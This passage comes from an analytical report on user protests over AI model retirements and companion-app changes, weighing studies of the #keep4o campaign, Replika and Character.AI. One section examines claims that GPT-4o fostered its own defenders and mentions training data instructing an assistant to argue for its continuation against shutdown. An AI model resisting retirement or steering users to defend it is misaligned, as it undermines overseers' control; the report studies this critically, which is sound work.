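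Later in 2026, OpenAI began retiring models routinely. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 90 days after releasing GPT-5.2. In June, OpenAI said that models would usually stay for 90 days after their successors came out.

The rule did not cover every model. On May 28 OpenAI gave 90 days' notice for o3, a reasoning model, but only about 30 for GPT-4.5, describing both as models with limited use. In August 2025, when OpenAI restored the other old models to paying users, Altman had limited GPT-4.5 to the $200-a-month Pro plan because it needed so much computing power. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on June 26, and conversations begun with it continued in GPT-5.5. In September, *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* (Jin, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 would also be gone by the middle of October.

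On November 10 OpenAI announced that it would retire both Standard and Advanced Voice on December 11, leaving GPT-Live, which it had introduced in July. The reprieve of September 2025 will have lasted about 15 months. OpenAI said that voice use had nearly doubled since July and that virtually everyone who talked to ChatGPT already used GPT-Live. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* reported that a small but vocal group was protesting on Reddit and X.

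Two weeks later, users protested the retirement of GPT-5.6. *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (Blake, 2026) reports complaints that the replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior. *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (Qué!, 2026) gives the retirement date as December 23 and describes similar protests on X. A version of GPT-5.6 had become the default for free users only in August, so some people came to regard it as theirs within a few months.

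| What OpenAI set out to retire | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and seven other models, August 2025 | None | GPT-4o back for all paying users after five days |
| Standard Voice, September 2025 | 30 days | Reprieve |
| GPT-5, February 2026 | Three months | Went ahead |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Went ahead despite the petition |
| GPT-4.5, June 2026 | About 30 days | Went ahead |
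| Standard and Advanced Voice, December 2026 | 31 days | Due on December 11 |
| GPT-5.6, December 2026 | About a month | Due on December 23 |

### Safety fixes and product changes

Only two of these episodes were clearly about safety. The April 2025 rollback, which users had asked for, removed a behavior that OpenAI considered harmful. Routing was meant to give people in distress better answers, but some users disliked it. OpenAI kept routing and changed how it worked. It continued to reserve the right to switch models for safety even after it dropped the other kind of automatic switching.

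Judging by its explanations, OpenAI retired the voice modes, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.6 because it wanted fewer things to maintain or preferred something newer. Users may have cared deeply about what they were losing, but nobody had to weigh their loss against a danger that retirement would remove.

OpenAI described GPT-5 as less sycophantic, so moving everyone to it from GPT-4o in August 2025 would have reduced flattery, whether or not that was the aim. Bringing GPT-4o back undid some of that reduction for the people who chose it, who may well have been the most exposed. OpenAI completed the change by retiring GPT-4o in February 2026, but it defended the decision by citing usage and quality. That spared the company an argument with its customers about whether the model they loved was bad for them. The retirement is weak evidence that a developer can hold to an unpopular safety fix, because OpenAI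 never asked users to accept it as one.

People also protested over GPT-5.6 and held a funeral for Claude 3. These models came from different companies and had different manners, so part of the anger over GPT-4o was probably about losing something familiar, not just its flattery.

### Why OpenAI yielded in 2025 and held in 2026

GPT-4o was most users' default until the day OpenAI removed it in August 2025, but by January 2026 almost everyone was using another model. OpenAI caused much of this shift by making GPT-5 the default and keeping GPT-4o from free users. We can therefore judge from the low usage how many people would notice GPT-4o's removal, which is what matters to a company expecting complaints. We can't judge how many would have picked it given a free choice.

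Better substitutes probably mattered as much, partly because they divided the opposition. In August, the people who used GPT-4o for work and the people who had a companion there wanted the same thing. Six months of legacy access gave the first group time to move their work, and warmer models gave an alternative to people who had only liked GPT-4o's manner. By February the campaign had to rely more on people who would not accept any other model, even a better GPT-5.2.

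OpenAI handled Standard Voice the same way. It kept the mode in 2025 while it worked on complaints about the replacement, then scheduled Standard Voice for retirement once almost everyone had moved to a newer mode. In both cases, OpenAI waited for most users to leave before retiring the older option. Two cases from one company don't prove much, though, and better substitutes also reduce usage, so it is hard to separate the effect of low usage from the effect of better substitutes.

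Advance notice explains less than one might expect about why OpenAI did not back down over GPT-4o in 2026. The notice did answer a complaint that Altman had accepted as fair, that OpenAI had acted without warning. But it was only half as long as the 30 days OpenAI gave for Standard Voice in 2025, when the company did back down.

Of the possible explanations for GPT-4o's retirement, lawsuits are the hardest for outsiders to test. The first suit blaming ChatGPT for a user's death came in late August 2025, about two weeks after OpenAI restored the model, and others had followed by the time it was retired. A company facing such claims has reason to withdraw the model involved and reason not to give safety as its motive, so we can learn little from OpenAI's silence on the point. But OpenAI left GPT-4o in the API, let business customers keep it in their customized chatbots until April, and retired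 several less controversial models on the same day, which looks more like a broad retirement of models than an emergency withdrawal. Still, the legal risk was probably greatest with ordinary subscribers who confided in ChatGPT, and they lost access first, so I would not rule out the lawsuits.

Timing also helped the first protest. In August 2025, complaints were spoiling the launch of GPT-5, and OpenAI could quiet many of them within days by restoring a model it already had. In February 2026, OpenAI had no launch on that scale to protect, and a second reversal would have given users reason to think that no retirement date was final.

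Most of the evidence favors the simpler explanation, that OpenAI gave in when many customers were still using what it took away and held firm once most had moved on. GPT-5.6 may test this explanation if it still has a large following on December 23, when OpenAI is due to retire it.

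## Who were GPT-4o's defenders, and were they right about what they lost?

Researchers have studied a few thousand of GPT-4o's defenders, mostly people who posted on X. They wrote more about companionship, GPT-4o's manner and OpenAI's conduct than about work. They had good reason to complain that OpenAI had changed a product they paid for and given them little notice. Their claim that newer models had lost empathy is harder to judge. The main study of this claim found no loss, but it tested an older version of GPT-4o than the one they missed.

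### What people said they had lost

Lai collected the public English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag #Keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025, a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all the posts and marked which of ten overlapping categories each one fitted, if any, such as treating the model as a companion or using it to get work done. About 27% of the posts showed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% showed practical dependence on it, with 6% showing both. Nearly three in five posts fitted none of the categories.

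The 13% figure overstates how much of the protest was about work. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, described getting tasks done. More of the practical group, 143 posts, fell under what Lai calls "personal relevance," which covers feeling validated, confident and understood. Users who missed feeling that way may have been missing the model's flattery.

Lai's finding that posts with words such as "forced" often made claims about rights rests on only 31 posts, 16 of which made such claims. With so few posts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. Milder posts, which said that users had "no option" or couldn't choose, used rights language no more often than posts that said little or nothing about choice. The method may also have produced some of the effect. The researchers searched for set phrases, and their examples of coercive language include "removed without consent," while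 "consent" counts as rights language, so a post with that phrase could be counted as both.

Lai's study couldn't show who joined the #keep4o movement or why, because every post in the sample already carried the campaign's hashtag. The movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) nevertheless said Lai had proved that a user deprived of choice is twice as likely to join the resistance.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a longer period. Wu gathered 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag, written between August 2025 and March 2026 by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Wu sorted them using GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the one in dispute.

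Of the 57,419 posts that made sense on their own, 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Each post could count toward two reasons. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37% cited trust and the relationship with the model, 31% the model's manner and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Only 11% cited personalized help with things like work or study, or a history of working together. This agrees with Lai's finding that practical uses were a small part of the protest.

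Wu also recorded what people wanted OpenAI to do. Just under half of the posts made a demand, and many made more than one.

| Demand | Share of posts that made any demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Keep or restore access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop routing and other changes to the model's behavior | 21% |
| Let users choose a model and refuse a switch | 20% |
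| Stop portraying users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model, for example by publishing its weights | 4% |
| Pay compensation or offer other redress | 1% |

Users asked only for access to GPT-4o in about 5,100 posts and only for other things in about 15,900. OpenAI could have provided some of those other things, such as a fuller explanation or longer notice, and still retired the model. That might not have satisfied the users who asked for them, since they were all posting under a hashtag for keeping GPT-4o.

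Wu's percentages are provisional. When five language models and one person labeled the reasons in a sample of 200 posts, their choices overlapped by about 70% on average. Wu had not yet run the same check on the demands.

### Counting posts and counting people

Wu's sample has almost ten posts per account, so counting each post as a different person would overstate the number of protesters almost tenfold. People also post unevenly. In Lai's sample, more than half of the accounts posted once, while one posted 79 times. The ten most active accounts wrote 416 posts, more than the 402 that showed attachment to a companion. Those ten accounts could have written all of the companion posts, though they probably didn't. So although 27% of posts showed this attachment, the share of protesters who felt it could be different.

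People who follow a hashtag rarely count how many accounts are posting. Shortly before the February retirement, the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the movement was "gaining serious momentum," with hundreds of posts on X. At Wu's average of about ten posts per account, 300 posts would come from about 30 accounts.

At a rough guess, 400,000 people were still using GPT-4o each day in January 2026, and even all 6,270 accounts would be less than 2% of that number. This doesn't show that few people agreed with the protesters, because by Olson's reasoning most people who would benefit from a campaign leave the work to others. Some of the silent users may have wanted GPT-4o back just as much, and others may not have noticed that it had gone.

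A sample of #Keep4o posts can't show what share of ChatGPT's users wanted GPT-4o back, because the hashtag is itself a demand to keep the model. People who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use it. A researcher would see much the same posts whether 5% of users wanted GPT-4o back or 50% did, since nearly everyone using the hashtag would want it back in either case.

Wu had about 40 times as many posts as Lai, but the larger sample doesn't solve this problem because the posts came from the same kind of people. Both researchers acknowledge that their samples don't represent all users. Measuring users' opinion would require surveying ChatGPT users at random, which OpenAI could do far more easily than an outsider. The posts are better evidence of what active campaigners wanted and how they argued for it.

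### Does attachment limit the time for changing a model?

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) searched for terms such as "4o" instead of the campaign's hashtag, so its sample could include more people who were joking about the change or glad of it. The sample was 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from August 8 and 9, 2025, nearly all from X. Naito found that 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones expressed attachment. Almost a third of the English posts fitted none of the main categories, often because they were memes or in-jokes.

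The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the method may have widened it. Naito and a language model sorted the 150 posts separately, and Naito settled the 27 disagreements. Ambiguous posts went into the more emotional category, and posts with an unclear emotional tone were more common in Japanese. Naito attributes the difference to Japanese culture, in which people tend to define themselves through relationships, but did not test this explanation. The two groups may also have differed in age or in how they used ChatGPT.

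Naito argues more broadly from these posts that attachment shortens the period in which anyone can still change a model. Attached users may see even a safety update as the removal of a companion, and their anger makes the change harder for a company or regulator to carry out. If this is right, developers should correct harmful behavior before many users are attached. Naito also recommends keeping the old model available alongside the new one for a short time.

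The data support only the first step of the argument. Within two days, many people were describing a change of model as the loss of a companion. But all the posts came from the same 48 hours, so they can't show whether the period narrows over time. Naito didn't know how long each person had used GPT-4o or how attached they had been beforehand, and didn't measure what the protest cost OpenAI. The paper compares this dispute with three others, including one over filters on an image generator, but rates the attachment in each as low or high without measuring it.

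Later events only partly fit Naito's argument, since attachment seems to have delayed GPT-4o's retirement without preventing it. A researcher could test the argument directly by making the same change for people who had used a model for a week, a month and a year, then seeing which group objected most.

### The defenders' case

The campaign's petitions and forum posts explain its arguments in more detail than its short posts on X. The easiest argument to accept is the practical one. Jessica R, in *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Users*, describes writers, developers and students who had built their daily work around GPT-4o and tuned long chains of instructions to the way it responded. A new model can be better on average and still break those instructions, so users have to rewrite them. One person in Lai's sample, who used GPT-4o as a creative partner, called its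 sudden loss "a huge blow to business." But this argument supports a longer transition more strongly than the permanent access Jessica R wanted.

Other users valued the comfort GPT-4o gave them. In *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber describes talking to the model every day for more than a year and credits it with help through some of the hardest moments of their life. This person had always understood that it was an AI, so attachment doesn't require a mistaken belief about what the model is.

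People can tell whether something comforted them, but they are less reliable at judging whether its advice was sound. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, many participants called a sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair." A user could therefore be right that a chatbot was comforting even if its advice was bad.

The movement's strongest claim to public sympathy was about disability. It described GPT-4o as a "cognitive bridge" for neurodivergent people, such as autistic people and people with ADHD. In its own survey of 604 users, 79% of those who relied on the model as an accessibility aid said routing had made it harder or impossible to use. Some avoided ChatGPT in a crisis because they expected it to switch models. In the same group, 47% said their therapists viewed their use of GPT-4o positively, and none reported a negative view.

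People whom GPT-4o had harmed, or who had moved on, had little reason to answer that survey. The #keep4o movement also claimed that GPT-4o had improved users' lives about as much as antidepressants would, but it could not show this without a control group. But the complaint about routing doesn't depend on a representative sample. If some disabled people need replies in a steady, familiar manner, a switch mid-conversation could hurt them even while it protected others. OpenAI would need to know how many people routing hurt and how many it protected before it could say whether it did more good than harm.

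Subscribers also argued that they had paid for a choice of models. *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, a petition against routing, quotes Altman's phrase "Treat adult users like adults." *Let Users Choose*, a milder petition, welcomes new models and asks only for GPT-4o as an option. According to the movement, Altman said in a livestream in October 2025 that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o." People who renewed their subscriptions after hearing this had some reason to feel misled when OpenAI announced the retirement three months later, although a statement about current plans isn't a promise. Running an old model also takes money and staff time, and a monthly subscription does not normally entitle anyone to the same product forever.

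Many defenders resented being treated as ill. The movement objected to words such as "addiction" and "delusion" and to news stories about "AI psychosis," and argued that OpenAI had encouraged the attachment it now called unhealthy. The campaign page *Why Keep4o / Timeline* notes that Altman compared GPT-4o at its launch to *Her*, a film in which a man falls in love with an AI. Wu records that in November 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned," meaning that its behavior fell short of what its developers should want, and hoped it would die soon.

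This is a good argument about responsibility, because a company that invites people to treat its product as a companion should take some care over how it ends the relationship. The complaint about labels is also partly right, since diagnosing someone doesn't refute their argument. Someone can be unhealthily dependent on a model and still be right that 15 days was too little notice. But an employee's insulting remark doesn't show that the model was harmless.

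### Did newer models lose empathy?

Defenders often described GPT-4o's successors as cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested whether the newer models showed less empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, each ten messages long, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and a lonely retiree's daily chats with an AI. The researchers ran every script five times on each of three models, GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, a reasoning model they had included by mistake but kept. An automated system rated the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on empathy and five other qualities.

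Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that could easily be chance. In the mental health conversations, GPT-4o scored slightly lower than the other two models. The larger differences were in safety. GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing that a user was in crisis, scoring 9.20 to GPT-4o's 8.41. GPT-4o was better at avoiding advice that should come from a professional, scoring 9.70 to GPT-5-mini's 9.28. In one script, where a 17-year-old discloses self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

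This is evidence against the idea that newer models had become generally worse at responding to feelings. It doesn't show what GPT-4o's defenders lost, mainly because they had been using a different version. Keeman and Keeman tested the GPT-4o of August 2024, which OpenAI still offered to programmers. OpenAI had since updated the model in ChatGPT several times, and Wu notes that it never released a snapshot, or fixed copy, of the later version. In *GPT4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user asked for exactly that version and "not the available snapshots from 2024." GPT-5-mini was also smaller than the main GPT-5, to which subscribers who lost GPT-4o would normally have moved.

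The setup may also have hidden differences. The researchers instructed all three models to be "warm, helpful, and honest," which could make a cold model sound warmer. The empathy scores were so close to the maximum that no model had much room to stand out. No human rated the replies, and the scoring system belongs to the first author's company. The scripts also couldn't reproduce a shared history. A user who felt that GPT-4o understood them may have been thinking of a private joke or something it remembered from an earlier conversation.

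Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's quality varied more from one conversation to the next, and that people remembered its best moments. But GPT-4o's empathy varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied more than either without attracting a comparable following. They reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation, which is plausible but untested.

There is better evidence that the model's manner changed. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer and friendlier eight days after its launch. Wu also points out that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The defenders were therefore probably right that something had changed, and some of the change was deliberate. It is still unclear whether they missed empathy, flattery or familiarity. A blind test in which long-time users compared replies from the two models could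 help answer that. Outsiders can no longer run that test on the version in dispute, because OpenAI withdrew it from the API on February 17, 2026.

### Did GPT-4o recruit its own defenders?

Some observers believe GPT-4o helped bring about the campaign to save it. The main evidence comes from *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, for which Lopez (2025) searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand. Lopez found a recurring pattern from April 2025, in which a user would announce that ChatGPT had "awakened" as a character with its own personality, then begin posting long mystical texts written largely by the chatbot. Some users went on to share prompts for producing similar characters, start forums or campaign for AI rights. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, about 30% of cases led to a project of this kind.

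Most of the cases Lopez found had started with GPT-4o. Lopez writes that the model "inspired a successful campaign" for its own return in August 2025, and doubts this was just luck. One reader objected that the users may have sincerely believed these characters were conscious and tried to help them out of misguided kindness. Lopez agreed that altruism played a part but thought the chatbot had also inflated the users' sense of their own importance.

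The accounts show that some people published what GPT-4o wrote, including appeals on behalf of AI. They are much weaker evidence about the campaign, because Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern and had no comparison group. We therefore can't tell how common the pattern was or how many of GPT-4o's defenders fitted it.

The timing also makes it unlikely that GPT-4o organized the August protest. OpenAI removed the model without notice, so users did not know to discuss the removal with it beforehand, and most could not consult it while they campaigned. At most, it had made a protest more likely by deepening their attachment or talking about its own survival in general terms.

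February 2026 is a more likely case, because users then had 15 days to talk to GPT-4o about its retirement, and Wu's count of posts peaked around that time. But the movement alleged that OpenAI had by then instructed GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as "positive, safe, and beneficial." If so, the protest peaked while OpenAI was using GPT-4o to calm users.

GPT-4o could have contributed to the protests against its retirement without any tendency to preserve itself. A user who had already decided to protest might have asked it to draft a petition, and almost any chatbot would have done so. Another might have complained that the retirement was cruel, and a sycophantic model would tend to agree and perhaps suggest writing to OpenAI. If the model had raised the subject itself and urged people to act, that would be closer to recruitment.

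Researchers could distinguish sycophancy from self-preservation by telling a model in some conversations that its retirement is a tragedy and in others that it is good news. A model that is merely sycophantic would agree both times, whereas one that favors its own survival would dispute that its retirement is good news. Some of the materials for this test already exist. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), which is not about GPT-4o, describes 504 user messages on subjects such as shutdown and replacement, paired with instructions for an assistant to argue for its own continuation by citing working relationships and unfinished work. Researchers could send the same messages to several ordinary models and count how often each one defends itself.

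The counting would need care because the same researchers found that they could recast appeals to relationships as ordinary points about disruption and the cost of switching. A model that raises those points with a business may just be giving good advice.

Even if GPT-4o did defend itself, that would not show that it changed anyone's behavior. OpenAI could check its records to see whether the user or the model first mentioned protesting. A randomized experiment would provide stronger evidence. Before a model is retired, researchers could give some users the ordinary model and others a version instructed to stay neutral about the retirement, then compare how many in each group joined a protest.

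Without such evidence, ordinary loyalty is the simpler explanation, since people also defend products that can't talk to them. Residents of Miami, for example, smuggled in banned detergent. But protests can keep a model available even if the model doesn't seek its own survival. If developers keep the models that provoke the loudest protests, the models that create the strongest attachment will tend to last longer, whether or not that attachment is good for users.

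## What happened when companion apps changed their characters?

People fought for a chatbot's old character before GPT-4o's users did. In February 2023 Replika, a companion app (a chatbot product sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support), stopped its characters from engaging in sexual role-play. Seven weeks later it restored the feature for existing customers but not for new ones. Soulmate, a rival app, closed later that year, which left its users nothing to campaign for. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in November 2025, as scheduled.

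### Replika's update of February 2023

Replika's users design a character that can act as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) reports that the app had 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid. For $69.99 a year, subscribers could make the character a romantic partner, and many exchanged sexual messages with it. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had spent three years with a character called Lily Rose and had "married" her in the app.

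Luka, the company behind Replika, had reasons to restrict sexual role-play. The technology site Motherboard reports that in 2021 some users complained that characters kept starting it after being told to stop. Some reviewers said this had happened even though they had told the app they were underage.

On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of Replika users in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) objected that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and did not block people who said they were children. It also warned that an app designed to affect people's moods could increase the risks to vulnerable users. The order did not require Luka to change its characters, and Luka complied by blocking the app in Italy.

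At about the same time, Replika's characters everywhere stopped responding to sexual messages. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* notes that Luka didn't announce the change. Users found out when their characters changed the subject or replied, "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Tong that the Italian order had nothing to do with the decision and that she wanted to stop at "PG-13 romance." But when Luka wrote to the Garante in March about how it had responded to the order, it included its limits on sexual content, so the order probably influenced at least the later form of the policy.

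Butterworth called Lily Rose "a shell of her former self," and another user said Luka had "lobotomized" his Replika. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

The users had a good case against Luka, whether or not the restriction was justified. Kuyda said the company had never promised adult content, but it had advertised "NSFW" (not safe for work) pictures and "spicy selfies." Its former head of AI told Tong that Luka emphasized sexual content once it saw that this could raise subscriptions, though Kuyda disputed this. Subscribers had paid for a year of something that Luka then removed without warning.

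### Giving the feature back to old accounts only

On March 24, Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before February 1 could switch back to the earlier version. Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023) quotes her promise to return users' partners "exactly the way they were." Later customers would not get this option, but Luka planned to build them a separate app for romance, with advice from psychologists and relationship experts.

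Luka's statements about erotic content were inconsistent. Business Insider (2023) reported in a correction on March 30 that the company would not support any. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Luka wrote to the regulator a day later that it had kept sexual conversations for users active on February 1 and closed them to new users. The letter is better evidence because Luka was writing to an authority that could fine it, and because Butterworth had already switched Lily Rose back.

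By dividing customers by sign-up date, Luka met the protesters' main demand and ensured that the group that would fight a later removal could only shrink. New users had never had the feature. Some might have become attached to it, but people rarely campaign for a relationship they haven't had. If 10,000 people went back to the old version and a fifth of those remaining left each year, about 3,300 would be left after five years. By contrast, OpenAI restored GPT-4o to everyone who paid, so new subscribers could still become attached to it.

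Few people seem to have taken up Luka's offer at first. The day after the announcement, Kuyda said a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. At 3%, that would be 60,000 people if all 2 million users were eligible, or 7,500 if only subscribers were. Many had probably not heard the news yet, so the final share may have been higher.

Under the arrangement, Luka had to keep an old version running. TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025) reports that the company was still maintaining a model from 2020 for users who refused to move. Butterworth worried about the opposite, that Lily Rose would become "an obsolete model, forgotten by the developers."

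A more serious objection is that the division protected the wrong people. If sexual role-play was harmful, Luka left it available to the users most involved in it. The Garante also found that Replika did not verify anyone's age when the old accounts were created. Luka said that a paywall kept adult content from minors, but the cutoff date gave no added protection to any minor who had already got past the paywall.

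Luka promised the Garante stricter limits in Italy, where even paying users would get romance without sex. The regulator suspended its order in June 2023, on conditions that included better age checks. In April 2025 it found that someone Replika had turned away as too young could still register by using a private browser window and another email address. The Garante fined Luka €5 million.

### How strongly users reacted

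De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify the tone of 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit, written before and after the February update. Negative posts rose from an average of 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Because people were posting far more overall, the share of negative posts is a better measure. It rose by 11 percentage points, whereas over the same weeks of 2022 it fell by one point. The difference between the two years was almost twice the typical day-to-day variation (Cohen's d = 1.84). A later Replika update that added a feature produced no similar rise.

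Posts that mentioned refunds went from 3 to 321. Posts with terms related to mental health problems went from 4 to 63. Their share of all posts rose fivefold but remained small, from 0.13% to 0.65%, and the use of these terms doesn't establish that a user had a mental health problem. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labeled sad and found that 65 expressed sadness explicitly and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the user's Replika.

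These reactions could come from users who felt cheated as customers or from users who were grieving. To separate the two, the researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. On a 100-point scale, users rated how much they would mourn their Replika at 64, compared with 47 for a favorite brand (d = 0.57) and 75 for a pet. They did not expect to be significantly more disappointed by losing Replika than by losing a favorite app or car. In another survey, 101 users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. Both samples came from Replika's online communities, where devoted users are easiest to find.

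The researchers then tested what makes a change feel like a loss. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either left their companion the same or made it cold and rejecting. Half also read that they could return to the original version.

| Imagined update | Mourning without the option to return | Mourning with the option |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |

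The option reduced mourning for a companion that had turned cold (d = 0.44), but people still mourned much more than when the companion hadn't changed. In that case, the option made matters slightly worse, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. The researchers attribute the mourning largely to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same one.

Improvements can have a similar effect. In another experiment, with 302 users, people scored 21 for mourning when a companion became better at understanding language, compared with 14 when it hadn't changed. They scored 40 when it became able to love more than 600 other users at the same time, although they agreed that it was technically more capable. All of these people were imagining an update, so the scores measure what they expected to feel.

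De Freitas and colleagues later extended the forum research to ChatGPT. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that their article in *Nature Human Behaviour* covers 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after Replika's update and the launch of GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

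The size of the increase in negative posts about Replika is uncertain. The daily averages in the 2024 paper imply that about 25% of posts were already negative before the update, which would make the increase about half as large. Both papers still found a clear change for the worse.

### Soulmate's users had nobody to persuade

Some people who left Replika over the update moved to Soulmate, and Futurism reports that some stayed there after Replika restored the feature. These users faced a second loss when Soulmate's developer decided to close the app. They could not expect to win back an earlier version by protesting, because the whole service was ending.

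Banks (2024) asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described a literal or metaphorical death, and most coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform. A few were merely disappointed, according to Syracuse iSchool, where Banks works.

Users' choices depended partly on what they thought a companion was. According to Lai's summary of Banks's findings, people who saw the persona as portable tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who thought it belonged to one app grieved its loss as a final death. Futurism describes one user of each kind. Mike Hepp asked his companion, Sam, a series of questions before the closure and used them to build an imitation on another app. A user called Coyote asked her companion, Allur, whether she should do the same. The chatbot told her not to, and she held a mourning ritual the day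 before the app closed.

Strong attachment therefore doesn't always produce a constituency. Soulmate's users had a shared stake and forums where they supported one another, but they had little influence over a developer that was giving up the product. In Hirschman's terms, they chose exit over voice, and rebuilding a persona elsewhere made leaving easier.

A behavior fix can also fail if users switch apps. A user who leaves Replika for a more permissive app still gets sexual role-play, and Replika's developer can no longer do anything about it. Developers that correct their companions when competitors don't may lose the users they were most worried about.

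### Character.AI's restriction on minors

Character.AI lets people talk to characters created by other users. On October 29, 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the decision came after several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children.

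Character.AI phased in its restriction on open-ended chats for teenagers. Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25* describes a daily limit of two hours that would shrink until the full restriction began. Silberling (2025), in *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*, reports that the company offered interactive fiction as a replacement, in which teenagers could still use their favorite characters.

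Whatever objections teenagers raised did not stop the restriction, which Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, still listed in its guide to the app in May 2026. The 27 days' notice and the substitute may have helped, but teenagers were also poorly placed to resist. Adults kept their chats and had little reason to join a protest, while families' lawsuits gave the company a strong reason to keep the restriction.

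Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the limit, but that there were questions about how the company would verify ages. Weak age checks could also reduce resistance, because a 16-year-old who passes for an adult has no reason to protest. The fact that the rule has survived therefore doesn't prove that teenagers stopped having these conversations.

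Character.AI cut off existing users if they were under 18, whereas Replika spared people who were already attached. Character.AI's approach offers more protection if the chats are dangerous, but it also takes the chats away from young people who may already depend on them.

### Distress at the loss and distress at the method

The way Luka restricted Replika probably added to users' grief, which is often cited as a measure of their attachment. The company gave no notice or explanation, and users did not know whether the change was permanent. The refusals also came from the characters, so a decision by Luka could feel like rejection by a partner. The same restriction might have hurt less if Luka had sent users a message explaining what it had changed.

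*“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that the end of a relationship with a companion chatbot need not be harmful, but can become traumatic when a company cuts it off without a managed transition. It proposes companions that help users build skills for human relationships before the users leave. The evidence for this proposal is still thin. The experiment by De Freitas and colleagues shows that people expect to mourn less if they can reverse a change, but reversing a fix brings back the behavior it corrected. They did not test advance notice or a gradual change, which would leave the fix in place.

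Distress after an abrupt change is poor evidence that the change itself was wrong or that users were too attached to accept any change. Some might have coped with a slower one. A developer could learn more by introducing the same restriction overnight for some users and over two months for others, but it would have to consider whether the overnight version was ethical.

Two Chinese companies came close to running that comparison in July 2026, when new rules on companion chatbots took effect. Sixth Tone reports that Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion feature at once, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app before deleting them. The two apps had different users, and Doubao offered a transfer as well as more time, so even a clear difference in distress would not show whether the transfer or the extra time had helped.

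## How did vapers and sellers weaken limits on flavors in the United States?

Vapers helped stop a national ban on flavored e-cigarettes in 2019, when President Donald Trump feared losing their votes. Since then, companies appear to have done more than vapers to loosen the limits, through lawsuits and lobbying. In May 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco products, authorized fruit-flavored vapes for the first time. California voters, by contrast, upheld a flavor ban in 2022.

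### Organizing in vape shops

A vape, or e-cigarette, heats a liquid that usually contains nicotine, and the user inhales the aerosol. Many adults took up vaping to stop smoking and often chose sweet flavors, which also appeal to teenagers.

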